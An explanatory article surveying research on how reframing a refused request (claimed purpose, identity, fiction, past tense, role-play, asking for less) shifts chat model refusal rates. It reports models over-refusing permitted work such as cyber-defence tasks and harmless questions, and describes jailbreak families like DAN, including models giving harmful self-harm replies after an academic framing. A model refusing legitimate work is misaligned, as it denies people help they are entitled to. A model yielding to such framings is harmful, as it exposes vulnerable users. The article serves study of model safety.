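# Prompt framing workarounds for chat models and why they are unreliable as a safety bypass

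## What is a prompt framing workaround, and which ones do people use?

A prompt framing workaround is a change to the wording around a request that an AI chat model has refused. The user still wants the same thing, but now says it is for a class, a friend or a novel, or asks how people used to do it. Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to decline some requests, and the surrounding words affect whether the models decline.

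Framing workarounds are a type of jailbreak, which is any input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to withhold. Some jailbreaks require programming skill or access to a model's internals, but reframing a request takes only a sentence, and people who would never call themselves jailbreakers do it. Neither users nor developers can reliably predict whether a new framing will work, and one that works once may fail on another model or even on a second try.

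### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first pretrain a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text and has no particular tendency to decline requests. It might follow a question about locks with an answer or with more questions about locks, since both patterns occur in the training text.

Chat models learn to refuse during the training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model written examples of requests with good replies, and for some of those requests the good reply is a polite refusal. In preference training, which builds on this, people or other models compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a scoring model on these comparisons and then adjust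 the chat model so that its replies score higher. In direct preference optimisation, a newer method, developers use the comparisons to adjust the chat model without a scoring model. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, describe supervised fine-tuning, often followed by one of these two methods, as the way developers align models with human preferences.

The comparisons reward both useful answers and refusals of harmful requests. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) points out that these two aims conflict when a request is harmful. Developers generally prioritize safety. The model learns a tendency to decline harmful requests, which is stronger for requests that resemble the training examples than for unfamiliar ones.

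An older comparison shows how much refusal depends on this later training. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested six models of that year on 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy disallowed. Dolly, an open model without preference training, answered about 86% of the time, while ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answered 41% of the time and GPT-4 44%. These figures look high partly because the questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material, which the models often answered. Vicuna also had no preference training but answered only 48% of the time. Its makers had fine-tuned it on text from a model that did have such training, and it learned some of that model's refusal behavior from the text.

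Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Let Them Down Easy!* that developers train models to refuse potentially harmful requests whether or not the user means any harm. In an ordinary chat, the user's own words are the model's only information about who is asking and why, and the model usually cannot verify them.

Many products also protect the model with account checks and a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks harmful exchanges. A block can look like a refusal to the user, but it comes from the classifier rather than the chat model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) screened thousands of prompts for a test of nine commercial models and logged classifier blocks separately from the models' own refusals, reasoning that no conversational turn can change a block.

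### What changes in a reframed request

Framing is everything in a request except the thing asked for: the stated purpose, the speaker, the grammatical person, the tense, the genre and the tone. The thing asked for might be something harmless, such as how to pick a pin-tumbler lock, the kind on most front doors. A row of spring-loaded pins of different lengths keeps the lock's cylinder from turning. The right key lifts each pin to the height that frees the cylinder. A person picking the lock lifts the pins with a thin tool instead, usually one at a time, while keeping a light turning pressure on the cylinder.

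A user could ask plainly how to pick such a lock. The same user could say they are a student and the question came up in a course on physical security, or that they are asking for a curious friend. They could also ask for help with an accurate story scene in which a character kneels at a door and picks the lock, or ask how locksmiths picked these locks in the 1920s.

All five versions of the question involve the same pins, springs and turning pressure, and a full answer to any of them would contain the same few facts. But the model receives a different text each time. One includes a classroom, another a piece of fiction, and another a date a century ago, and each resembles different parts of the model's training data.

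A frame can also make a less specific reply acceptable. A scrape and a click may be enough for a reader of the short story, and a paragraph about the tools of the trade may satisfy a reader interested in the 1920s. The model can write either one without explaining the lock's pins, which avoids a refusal but leaves the user without the answer.

Several other kinds of jailbreak change something other than the framing. A cipher or an encoding turns the lock question into a string that a casual reader couldn't understand. An adversarial suffix is a string of characters, often gibberish, that a program finds by repeated trial against a model and adds to the end of the request. Someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can train it to stop refusing and then ask the plain question. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 published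 attacks by whether they alter the question and how they produce the altered version. Human-written prompts form one class, obfuscation forms another, and most of the rest use automated search. One attack leaves the wording unchanged and changes only the settings by which the model picks its next word.

A framing workaround stays in ordinary readable language. Anyone can see what the user is asking for and what reason the user gives.

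| Kind of framing | What changes | The lock question in this framing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The reason for asking | It is for an assignment on physical security |
| Claimed identity | Who is asking | The user is an apprentice locksmith |
| Third person | Whom the question concerns | A friend would like to know how it works |
| Fiction and role-play | The genre, or the character the model is to play | A burglar in a short story opens the door, or the model speaks as a retired locksmith |
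| Hypothetical or past tense | The time, or whether the event is real | How locksmiths did it in the 1920s, or how one would do it if every key in town vanished |
| Social pressure | The tone, and the relation between user and model | The user pleads urgency, flatters, insists or cites an authority |
| Asking for less after a refusal | The conversation before the request | The user asks for a manual covering every lock on sale, meets a refusal, then asks about this one |

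The kinds overlap. The student in the example gives both a reason and an identity, and a novelist who mentions a deadline adds pressure to fiction. Giarrusso and colleagues classified jailbreaks using earlier literature and 1,364 conversations in which students at Sapienza University in Rome attacked an Italian model. They put role-play, fictional scenarios and research-style pretexts in a single family, and note that people often combine them. Persuasion is a separate family that includes appeals to authority, emotion and urgency, as well as plain repetition. Claims to hold administrator rights over the model belong to another family, "privilege escalation", although they are also claims about identity.

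Asking for less differs from the other workarounds in the table because the user changes the request itself. Jordan's experiment shows why it still belongs there. He worded the final, smaller request identically in every condition, but in one it opened the conversation and in another it followed a larger request that the model had just refused. Any difference in the replies therefore came from what preceded the request. Psychologists call this technique "door in the face" when people use it on each other.

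### How researchers count refusals

Chat models pick each next token partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in the next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found two conversations in the public logs of Vicuna that opened with an identical request for a speech of the kind gangsters give to their younger brothers, "a little more violent". The model declined in one and wrote the speech in the other. Because a single try reveals little, careful studies sample several replies to each prompt. The refusal rate is the share of those replies in which the model declines.

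A model complies when its reply delivers what the user asked for. The compliance rate and the refusal rate may not add up to 100%, because some replies are neither a clear refusal nor a full answer. Zheng and colleagues distinguish five kinds of reply: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance (general information too vague to act on) and full compliance. In their user study, they counted everything short of full compliance as refusal. Another team could count a vague but friendly reply as an answer and report a much lower refusal rate for the same model.

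Jailbreak researchers usually report an attack success rate instead, which is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. Interpreting this rate requires knowing what counted as a success, how often the model answers without a jailbreak, and how many tries each method got. Shen and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it answered the question, not if it merely introduced the topic. With the shared jailbreak prompts in their collection, GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time, but it answered 41% of the same questions with no jailbreak. More tries also make a method look stronger. For most methods, Chu and colleagues drew one reply to each candidate prompt, but for the attack that varies the model's settings, they drew 50 replies to each question and counted a success if any one of them got through.

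Researchers usually have another language model, called an LLM judge, read each reply and label it according to written instructions. Early studies often searched for stock refusal phrases instead, which misses refusals in unusual words and wrongly counts a reply as a refusal if it apologises and then answers. Chu and colleagues compared existing methods of both kinds with human labels, found them useful but imperfect, and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each reply on three separate aspects. Judges also disagree with one another. The two that Kireyev used gave the same verdict on 89% of replies. Jordan used two judges from companies other than the one whose model was under test, and counted a reply as compliance only when both labelled it so. On a sample of 100 replies, a human reader agreed with 91% of the verdicts that the two judges shared. Requiring both judges to agree lowers every compliance figure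 somewhat, so comparisons within the study are safer than comparisons with figures from other studies.

Most findings about framing are differences between two such rates, measured in percentage points. In Jordan's test, Claude Opus 5 complied with the smaller request 29.3% of the time when it came first and 65.8% of the time after a refused larger one, a rise of 36.5 points. The same result could also be reported as compliance more than doubling. Jordan gives a 95% confidence interval of 28.2 to 45.0 points for the rise, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The range is wide because the test used 60 questions, and asking each one more often would narrow it only a little.

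### Who reframes, and why

People began posting ways around ChatGPT's refusals as soon as OpenAI released it in November 2022. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 of the most active over the following two months, including researchers at Microsoft and Google, artists, students and someone who kept inventory at a weed farm. Most said they did it out of curiosity and for fun. Some worried that the public would trust the systems too much if nobody showed how they broke, and a few did it for a living. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. The interviewees found their prompts fragile because developers kept updating the models. None admitted to wanting to do harm, as one would expect from volunteers found through their public posts.

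Between December 2022 and December 2023, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. The people or sites sharing them labelled 1,405 of these as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Nearly four in five of those accounts posted only one, while 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. In the most widely spread family, users told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who had no rules to follow. In other families, they set up a fictional world first or told ChatGPT to write every answer as a narrative. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of the ordinary prompts in the collection. They were close in meaning to the harmless prompts that people wrote for role-playing games, so it is hard to filter out jailbreaks without also blocking the harmless ones.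 The original DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI had patched against it. The collection is best read as a historical record of what people thought worth posting.

People copy many of these framings, but not all of them. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a user study in which 95% of the participants in the expert groups imitated jailbreak prompts already in circulation, while some novices came up with similar strategies by themselves. These strategies are familiar from ordinary conversation, where people give a reason or attribute a request to someone else when a plain request fails.

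Everyday attempts look plainer than the posted templates. Creo and colleagues assembled 2.2 million logged conversations and compared a large sample of them on a dozen measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far the text compresses. Jailbreak conversations barely differed from ordinary ones. However, the study counted a conversation as a jailbreak if the user's message scored above a threshold for toxic language, whatever the user intended. By that definition, a foul-mouthed joke would count as a jailbreak, while the short-story version of the lock question would count as ordinary chat. The study is therefore good evidence that toxic requests are simply worded, but weak evidence about polite reframing.

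The best figure for how common this behaviour is comes from a survey by Grosse and Ebert (2025), *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. They screened 3,270 British adults, a sample representative by age, gender and ethnicity, and in the summer of 2024 questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. About 28% had tried at least once to get something that the chatbot had deliberately refused. Well over half said that no chatbot had ever refused them a task, so roughly two in three of those who had met a refusal had tried to get past one. Their motives were almost evenly split between entertainment (121 people), exploring the system's limits (129) and wanting a particular piece of information (120), and many gave more than one. The question did not cover method, so a yes could mean a new framing or the same question again.

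Chat logs record what people do, so they don't depend on users' memories. Two studies from autumn 2026 used them to examine what users do after a refusal. Kireyev compared conversations that opened with nearly identical prompts, where the model happened to refuse one user and answer another. The conversations were divided into 13 groups, each from one model and one pool of users. In seven groups, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

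One group of users in Kireyev's data brought risky requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and did not give up easily, but even they mostly persisted without reframing the request. After a refusal, 41% of their messages were empty, which made the model produce a new reply. Of the messages that contained text, 78% retried or escalated the refused request, but only 17% used tactics that a judge labelled as jailbreak-style, compared with 5% after the model had answered.

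Fiction writers show a similar pattern. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) traced how people revised 275,635 story prompts in WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT models. The models refused about 23% of the sexually explicit prompts and 2% of the others. After a model refused a sensitive prompt, 17% of the next prompts repeated the same text within two hours. After it answered one, 8% did, so some of the repetition comes from people who only want another version of the story.

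Deshmukh and colleagues found that 83% of the chains of revised prompts that contained a jailbreak began with one. They conclude that people typically start with a jailbreak rather than turn to one after a refusal. That may be too strong, because they linked two prompts only when the texts shared at least half of their three-word sequences. A user who thoroughly reframed a request after a refusal, changing most of the wording, would appear in the data as someone starting a new chain. The logs also come from older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 mini, and from users who agreed to have their chats published in return for free access.

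Many people who reframe a request have an honest purpose and are responding to over-refusal, which is when a chatbot declines a harmless request. One of the British respondents was writing a book with a chatbot's help and had reached a gory scene. Another wrote that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong". People also reframe requests that a chatbot declines over ability rather than safety. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes an undergraduate who asked ChatGPT to answer a job-interview question about qualifications for a post in a student residence. ChatGPT replied that a language model has no personal qualifications. The student lost two turns but got past the refusal by rewording the request, as a jailbreaker would, though with no harmful aim.

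The survey and the logs don't show what share of reframers are in this position, and the wording of a request often doesn't show whether a particular user is. Zheng and colleagues built a set of 45 neutral-sounding requests that each fit both a benign and a harmful motive. One asks for classic jokes that have stood the test of time. It could come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone looking for material to use against a particular group. If the humorist is refused and then mentions the book, that gives the model a fact it lacked, but the other user can type the same sentence.

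## How far does an academic or professional purpose change what models refuse?

Stating an academic or professional purpose can nearly eliminate refusals or make them nearly certain, depending on the purpose and the model.

### A debating trick under seven framings

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) tested framings on a request that does little harm, helping someone dodge an argument. It covers three fallacies. Whataboutism answers a criticism by pointing to someone else's wrongdoing, an ad hominem attacks the person making the argument, and a red herring changes the subject. If the claim is that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, a red herring might be to reply that the bigger question is whether Qatar should have hosted it.

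Kanke picked 80 claims, 20 each of four kinds: true statements, widely held opinions, contested opinions, and falsehoods such as that the Earth is flat. Each claim went into 15 request templates. Four of the seven framings name and define a fallacy and have three templates each, one per fallacy, while the other three have one template each. Four models answered every request five times, each time in a new conversation, which produced 23,990 usable replies. Two smaller language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, labelled the replies without seeing the request or the name of the model that wrote them. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained an explicit decline.

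The table shows refusal rates in percent, averaged over the three fallacies where a framing has three templates.

| Framing | What the request contains | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A named fallacy and no purpose | 37.6 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Debate coach | The model coaches students who are learning to recognise manipulation | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
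| Political campaign | The user runs a campaign | 85.2 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Manipulation | The user wants to manipulate an opponent | 66.2 | 99.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Free choice | The model may pick any of the three fallacies | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unnamed, neutral | The model should avoid engaging with the claim | 67.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Unnamed, political | The same, for a campaign | 72.0 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

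DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 answered almost every request, so there were few refusals for a workaround to prevent. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused about a third of the direct requests and almost none of those with the debate coach frame. Most of that drop comes from requests for an ad hominem. Claude refused 96.5% of these when asked directly and GPT-5.5 refused 89.5%, but neither refused any with the coach frame. Neither model refused more than 15% of the direct requests for whataboutism or a red herring.

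The teaching purpose may not fully explain why Claude refused so rarely. The free-choice framing gives no purpose, and Claude still refused only 0.8% of the time. That template names the same fictional debate opponent as the ad hominem requests, and ad hominem was the fallacy Claude picked most often. However, in 75.5% of its free-choice replies, Claude surrounded the fallacy with disclaimers strong enough to undercut it, which Kanke calls a soft refusal.

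The coach template also differs from the direct one in several ways. It gives the model a role, adds an audience of students, states a protective aim, and asks for an example instead of a reply to use in the debate. The last difference arguably changes the request as well as its framing, since an example for a lesson is slightly different from a debate reply. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, and Kanke interprets the results as sensitivity to the structure of the whole request.

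The campaign results are easier to interpret because the political template is the direct template with one added sentence at the start, which says that the user is running a political campaign. When the request named a fallacy, that sentence raised refusals from 37.6% to 85.2% on Claude and from 32.8% to 100% on GPT-5.5. When the request named no fallacy, refusals rose from 2.0% to 90.8% on GPT-5.5 but only from 67.5% to 72.0% on Claude. The evidence that a stated purpose can raise refusals is therefore clearer than the evidence that it can lower them.

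Claude refused the user who claimed to be running a political campaign more often than the user who openly wanted to manipulate an opponent. Kanke treats both framings as declarations of manipulative intent, but running a campaign is a lawful job, and campaigning may be a sensitive category in its own right. OpenAI's usage policy already disallowed some political campaign material when Shen and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023. If developers still train models to be careful about campaigns, the professional purpose made refusal more likely by moving a fairly harmless request into a sensitive category.

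Even openly stating a wish to manipulate had uneven effects. Claude's refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 89.5% for requests for a red herring, but fell from 14.8% to 9.0% for requests for whataboutism. It is hard to think of a policy that would produce both changes.

The choice of claim made much less difference. Averaged over all models and templates, the refusal rate for a single claim ranged from 19.3% to 30.3%, a spread of 11 points. Kanke concludes that refusal depends on surface features of the request and hardly at all on the claim's content. The spread would be about twice as large without DeepSeek and Grok, which refused almost nothing for any claim and so pulled all the averages down and closer together. Claude refused 54.3% of requests about true claims and 38.7% of those about contested ones, and in eight replies it gave the claim's truth as its reason for refusing.

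The claim is also only the topic of the request. The user is asking for a fallacy, and replacing a red herring with an ad hominem raised Claude's refusal rate on direct requests by 95 points. Some of that increase may come from the named opponent, who doesn't appear in the direct requests for the other two fallacies. Still, what the user asked for mattered about as much as the framing, so the results don't support the stronger idea that models respond only to how a user asks.

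### The coach frame and labelled compliance

Under the coach frame, between 89.2% and 99.1% of each model's replies included the fallacy's name immediately before or after the fallacy itself. Kanke uses the term "labelled compliance" for a reply that both delivers the requested manipulation and identifies it as manipulation. For instance, a reply might introduce an example of whataboutism by name and then give it.

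The change is clearest on DeepSeek and Grok, where refusals do not account for it. When asked directly, both models produced the fallacy without any label or caveat at least 99.5% of the time. With the coach frame, DeepSeek did so in about 12% of replies and Grok in about 2%. The frame changed the output from a ready-made debating line to teaching material.

On GPT-5.5, the coach frame reduced the share of replies that a debater could use as written. Direct requests produced an unlabelled whataboutism 67.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for coach requests. For red herrings, the figures were 44.8% and 0.2%. A researcher who counted only refusals would miss this and call the coach frame a complete success.

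Labelled text can still do harm, because someone who wants to mislead an audience can leave the label out. The judges counted a labelled fallacy as a real one. Kanke proposes testing whether labelled replies do less harm in practice, but *DeflectBench* did not test replies on readers, so it has no evidence on this.

No person checked the judges' decisions either. The two judges agreed about refusal on 98.9% of replies and about labelling on 97.9%, which shows consistency but doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Explicit refusals and named fallacies are easy to recognise, so the figures for them are probably sound. Soft refusals are harder to judge, and Kanke treats the finer categories as provisional until people have checked them.

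The benchmark is also English-only, and each request opened a new conversation. People often reframe a request in the same chat, where the model's earlier refusal is still in the context, and in Jordan's experiment that alone could change the next reply by tens of points. The rates in the table therefore compare framings, but may not predict what happens when someone switches from the direct request to the coach frame mid-conversation.

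### When real permission raises refusals

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied people who really had the professional purpose they gave, unlike the imaginary campaigner in *DeflectBench*. The 2,390 conversations come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests served defence, and the students had permission to make them. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) still refused 12.2% of the time, under a broad definition of refusal that included generic help without usable details.

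The models refused 21.8% of prompts that indicated authorisation with a phrase such as "blue team", the usual name for the defending side, and 11.6% of prompts without one. This difference alone is weak evidence that such phrases caused refusals, because students may have mentioned their role mainly when a task already looked suspicious. Campbell and colleagues therefore rewrote prompts to remove the authorisation, and refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

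The rewriting makes it more likely that the authorisation itself helped reduce refusals, but how much is uncertain. The team describes rewriting prompts that the models had refused, so some of the drop may come from trying again. The published rates also imply that only about 6% of the prompts, well under 200 conversations, mentioned authorisation. The team found those prompts by keyword search, so some may have contained a word like "training" without claiming permission.

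Campbell and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the effect. A justification may mark the request as sensitive, or models may have learned to treat such claims as signs of an attack because attackers often make them. The study doesn't test either. If the effect is real, they suggest, it could also cause trouble for automated defence systems, whose operators often write the system's role and permissions into its standing instructions. However, all their data come from people typing single requests.

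Specialist words also raised refusals. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. They refused half of the prompts that contained both such a term and a mention of authorisation. But the wording can't fully explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the presence or absence of these words and phrases scored 0.57, while one given a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Into the Gray Zone* that context from a specialist field can also weaken refusals, by placing a request between the clearly harmless and the clearly harmful, where refusal becomes unreliable.

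### Professional framing in mental-health conversations

A professional frame can change a model's reply even when the model is unlikely to refuse. For *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) wrote 653 messages that a vaguely distressed person might send. They left out crises, requests for a diagnosis and jailbreak attempts, so the models had little reason to refuse. Each message had a base version and five reframed versions.

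The study measured "interpretive routing", which is whether a reply reads more into a message than the user put there. If someone writes that they have been feeling unsettled, a restrained reply offers support and perhaps asks a question. An interpretive reply infers hidden emotional causes and, in extreme cases, comes close to a diagnosis. A higher rate therefore means more speculation about the user, and doesn't show whether the model would refuse a request.

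Documentation framing, which rewrites the message as a record, had the strongest effect. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between the language models, it multiplied the odds of an interpretive reply by about six (coefficient 1.81). On Gemma-9B, it raised the share of interpretive replies from 35% in the base version to 96%. Framing the message as an attempt to understand the feeling roughly tripled the odds, and framing it as a request for psychologically informed guidance had a slightly smaller effect. Framing it as worry about later consequences roughly doubled the odds.

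Institutional framing, meaning a mention of a professional setting, had no detectable effect on average (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.53), but a professional writing style had a large effect.

The wording of the examples suggests a reason. The institutional version only adds "In a mental health support setting" before the user's own sentence. The documentation version replaces the user's "I" with a patient and adopts the language of clinical notes, which changes far more of the text and also who appears to be writing. A clinician who submits a note may well want an interpretation, so some of these replies could be reasonable answers to what seems to be a different request. Bedoui and colleagues describe the underlying scenario as constant across the versions, but a message from a distressed person may not be equivalent to a note about one.

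The audit's seven models are small and open, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Gemma model with nine billion. None is close to the commercial chatbots most people use. The audit is good evidence that professional wording affects how such models interpret a person's situation, but it can't show how often framing a request as documentation would get past a refusal on any model.

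### Academic framing and questions about self-harm

An academic purpose matters most when the user has already given a reason to worry. Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, tested this on several popular chatbots with two multi-step conversations, one about suicide and one about self-harm. According to The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025), the academic framing often got past the safeguards, even when the user began by saying they intended to hurt themselves.

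In such a conversation, the model can't check the stated purpose, but the user's earlier words contradict it, and a careful reader would give those words more weight. The study had only two test cases, so it shows that this failure occurred on several products but can't show how common it was across other conversations.

Newer models do much better on the same tests. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran the two scenarios 100 times each on six later general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. The models gave only safe replies in nearly 100% of runs. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes a rival mental-health chatbot called Ash. The company would benefit from finding faults in general chatbots, so this favourable result is more believable than an unfavourable one would be.

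The same team found that a much simpler academic purpose still affected most of these models. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had earlier tested ChatGPT with accounts for simulated teenagers. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* reports that its testers easily sidestepped refusals by saying a request was for a presentation or for a friend. Stamatis and colleagues took 30 CCDH prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and substance use, sent each one 100 times, and followed every reply with a line saying the request was for a presentation. An LLM judge decided which replies were potentially harmful.

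On Kimi K2, the share of harmful replies rose from 25.1% before the follow-up to 75.7% after it. On GPT-5.2, it fell from 42.7% to 39.3%, a change too small to mean much with 30 prompts. On the other four general models, it rose by between 10 and 34 percentage points. Ash, the company's own product, had the lowest rates, but its share also roughly doubled, from 6.2% to 12.3%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the purpose. The follow-up went out whether or not the model had refused, and no comparison message repeated the request without mentioning a presentation, so some of the rise may come from asking a second time. Still, the two tests together show that a model can resist a known academic script and yet give more harmful replies after a single line about a presentation.

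Schoene, Canca and colleagues (2026) covered a wider set of topics in their follow-up, *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!* They tested models on 16 conditions from the standard American psychiatric manual, using four kinds of adversarial prompt. The safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm. For some other conditions, including eating disorders and substance use disorder, failure rates reached 100%.

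Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* adds that the safeguards failed more often when the user's intent was hidden. The article reports an overall failure rate of 81% for recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, with Claude and Grok doing best. It mentions eight chatbots and the paper's abstract mentions six, so the two accounts may not cover the same tests. The four kinds of prompt also included more than academic framing, and the published summary doesn't separate their effects.

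The improvement on suicide and self-harm seems limited to those topics. If developers had trained the models to discount convenient stated purposes in general, responses about eating disorders should have improved too. Developers probably strengthened the safeguards where researchers, journalists and lawsuits had drawn attention to failures, although none of these studies could show what the companies changed.

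### Claims about who is asking

A professional purpose often includes a claimed identity, such as nurse, teacher or blue team member. A bolder claim is to be the model's developer. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral that the user had helped to build them and asked whether they could confirm this from the conversation alone. All four answered that they could not.

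They were right, since they had no staff records or credentials to check. A more detailed claim doesn't solve the problem, because someone who explains the model's design correctly could have learned it from published papers or another chatbot. Proof would have to come from outside the conversation, for instance from an account whose holder the company has already verified.

Abbas and Xu made the right answer fairly easy by telling the assistants to consider whether they could verify the claim. People who reframe a request rarely do this. They mention a job in passing and then ask for what they want, and the model can take the job into account without assessing whether the claim is true. A model that correctly responds that it can't verify a user's claim to be a developer may still answer a supposed teacher differently from a supposed campaigner.

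## What do third-person, fictional and past-tense framings change?

Most tested models, including some of the leading ones from late 2025, refuse less often when a request is put in the past tense. There is much less evidence on third-person framing, and some of it suggests the opposite effect. Playing a character makes models worse at telling harmful questions from harmless ones, at least early in a conversation.

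### Three meanings of "third person"

Instead of inventing a job or a course, a user can leave themselves out of the request. People call at least three ways of doing this "third person". The user can ask on behalf of someone else, such as a friend who is curious about locks. They can narrate a situation in which another person faces the choice or makes the request. Or they can have the model speak as a character, such as a retired locksmith. "Third person" is a loose name for this kind of role-play, because the model will usually write "I".

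There is hardly any evidence on whether asking on a friend's behalf lowers refusals. Many people believe that third-person, fictional and past-tense framings all do, since the person with the questionable aim is no longer the one typing. CCDH's testers reported that asking for a friend worked, but Stamatis and colleagues repeated the experiment only with the claim about a presentation. A proper test would send the same questions many times with "I" and with "my friend" and compare the refusal rates. Very few such comparisons from 2026 exist, if any.

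### Narrating from outside

The closest evidence on refusal concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that nine such models refused harmful requests more often when the prompt reported the request in the third person than when it presented the task in the first person, as the model's own. Safety considerations first appeared at about step 3 of the reasoning with third-person prompts and about step 9 with first-person prompts.

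Some of that delay comes from longer reasoning. Safety considerations appeared a third of the way through the third-person chains, which averaged 9 steps, and just over halfway through the first-person chains, which averaged 17. The comparison also covers only two unusual wordings, with no plain request as a baseline, so it can't show whether the third person raised refusals or the first person lowered them.

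In this experiment, "I" refers to the model, whereas in "I want to know" it refers to the user. The result therefore doesn't predict the effect of swapping "I" for "my friend", but it does count against the general idea that distance makes a model less careful.

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) also compared the two perspectives, but it measured judgement, not refusal. It contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas written by people, such as one in which a doctor must decide who gets a kidney and one of the patients is a close friend. Each dilemma comes with descriptions of a "Character A" who holds particular values, and the model decides whether Character A would find a certain action acceptable. In the first-person version, the model considers the dilemma as its own.

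Lee and colleagues measured how easily a character description could steer a model towards one value when it conflicts with another. Suppose a model's answers average 0.6 without a description, on a scale where 0 means it always sides with safety and 1 means it always sides with self-esteem, and average 0.15 with a character who puts safety first. The model has moved 0.45 out of a possible 0.6, so its steerability towards safety is 0.75. Steerability towards self-esteem works the same way in the other direction, where the largest possible move is 0.4.

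For most pairs of values, models were easier to steer in the third person. When safety was paired with self-esteem, however, the first person worked better for steering models towards safety. Lee and colleagues think this is because developers emphasise safety so strongly in training.

None of the dilemmas asked the model for something it should decline, so the results contain no refusal rates and don't show that an easier-to-steer model is more likely to comply with such requests. A model that follows a character's values closely might write a more convincing burglar or a more scrupulous locksmith.

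### When the model plays a character

There is better evidence on role-play. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*. They then asked the models questions from XSTest, which mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a Python script.

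They wanted to know what happens to a role over a long conversation. Generating a new conversation for every test question would have cost too much, so they generated each conversation once and cut it at ten points, from the start to more than 100 rounds in. They added every test question at every cut. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character about its life and tastes or asked for everyday help, such as a shortbread recipe.

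At the start, the models answered more harmful questions in character than they did without a role, but they also refused more harmless ones. If role-play only loosened the models' safeguards, refusals of harmless questions should have fallen too.

Some of those refusals had little to do with safety. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini 2.5 Flash without a role placed her in Mickey's Toontown. Playing Juno MacGuff, the sarcastic teenager from the film *Juno*, it replied that it was not some Disney character's personal assistant. Answers to harmful questions could also fail to address what was asked. A small Gemma model playing Michael Scott didn't refuse a threatening question about a local politician, but it treated the question as one about exposing the politician's failings and gave no dangerous help.

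As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful questions and behaved more as they did without an assigned character. By the end, about 41% fewer word patterns distinguished in-character replies from ordinary ones. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description of the character, which the model receives only once, at the start.

Refusals of harmless questions did not fade in the same way, and they became more common in the interview conversations. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first helped with a question about staging a massacre for a television show. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused "even for a fictional TV show". As the model regained its caution about harmful questions, it also stopped giving an answer that a scriptwriter could legitimately need.

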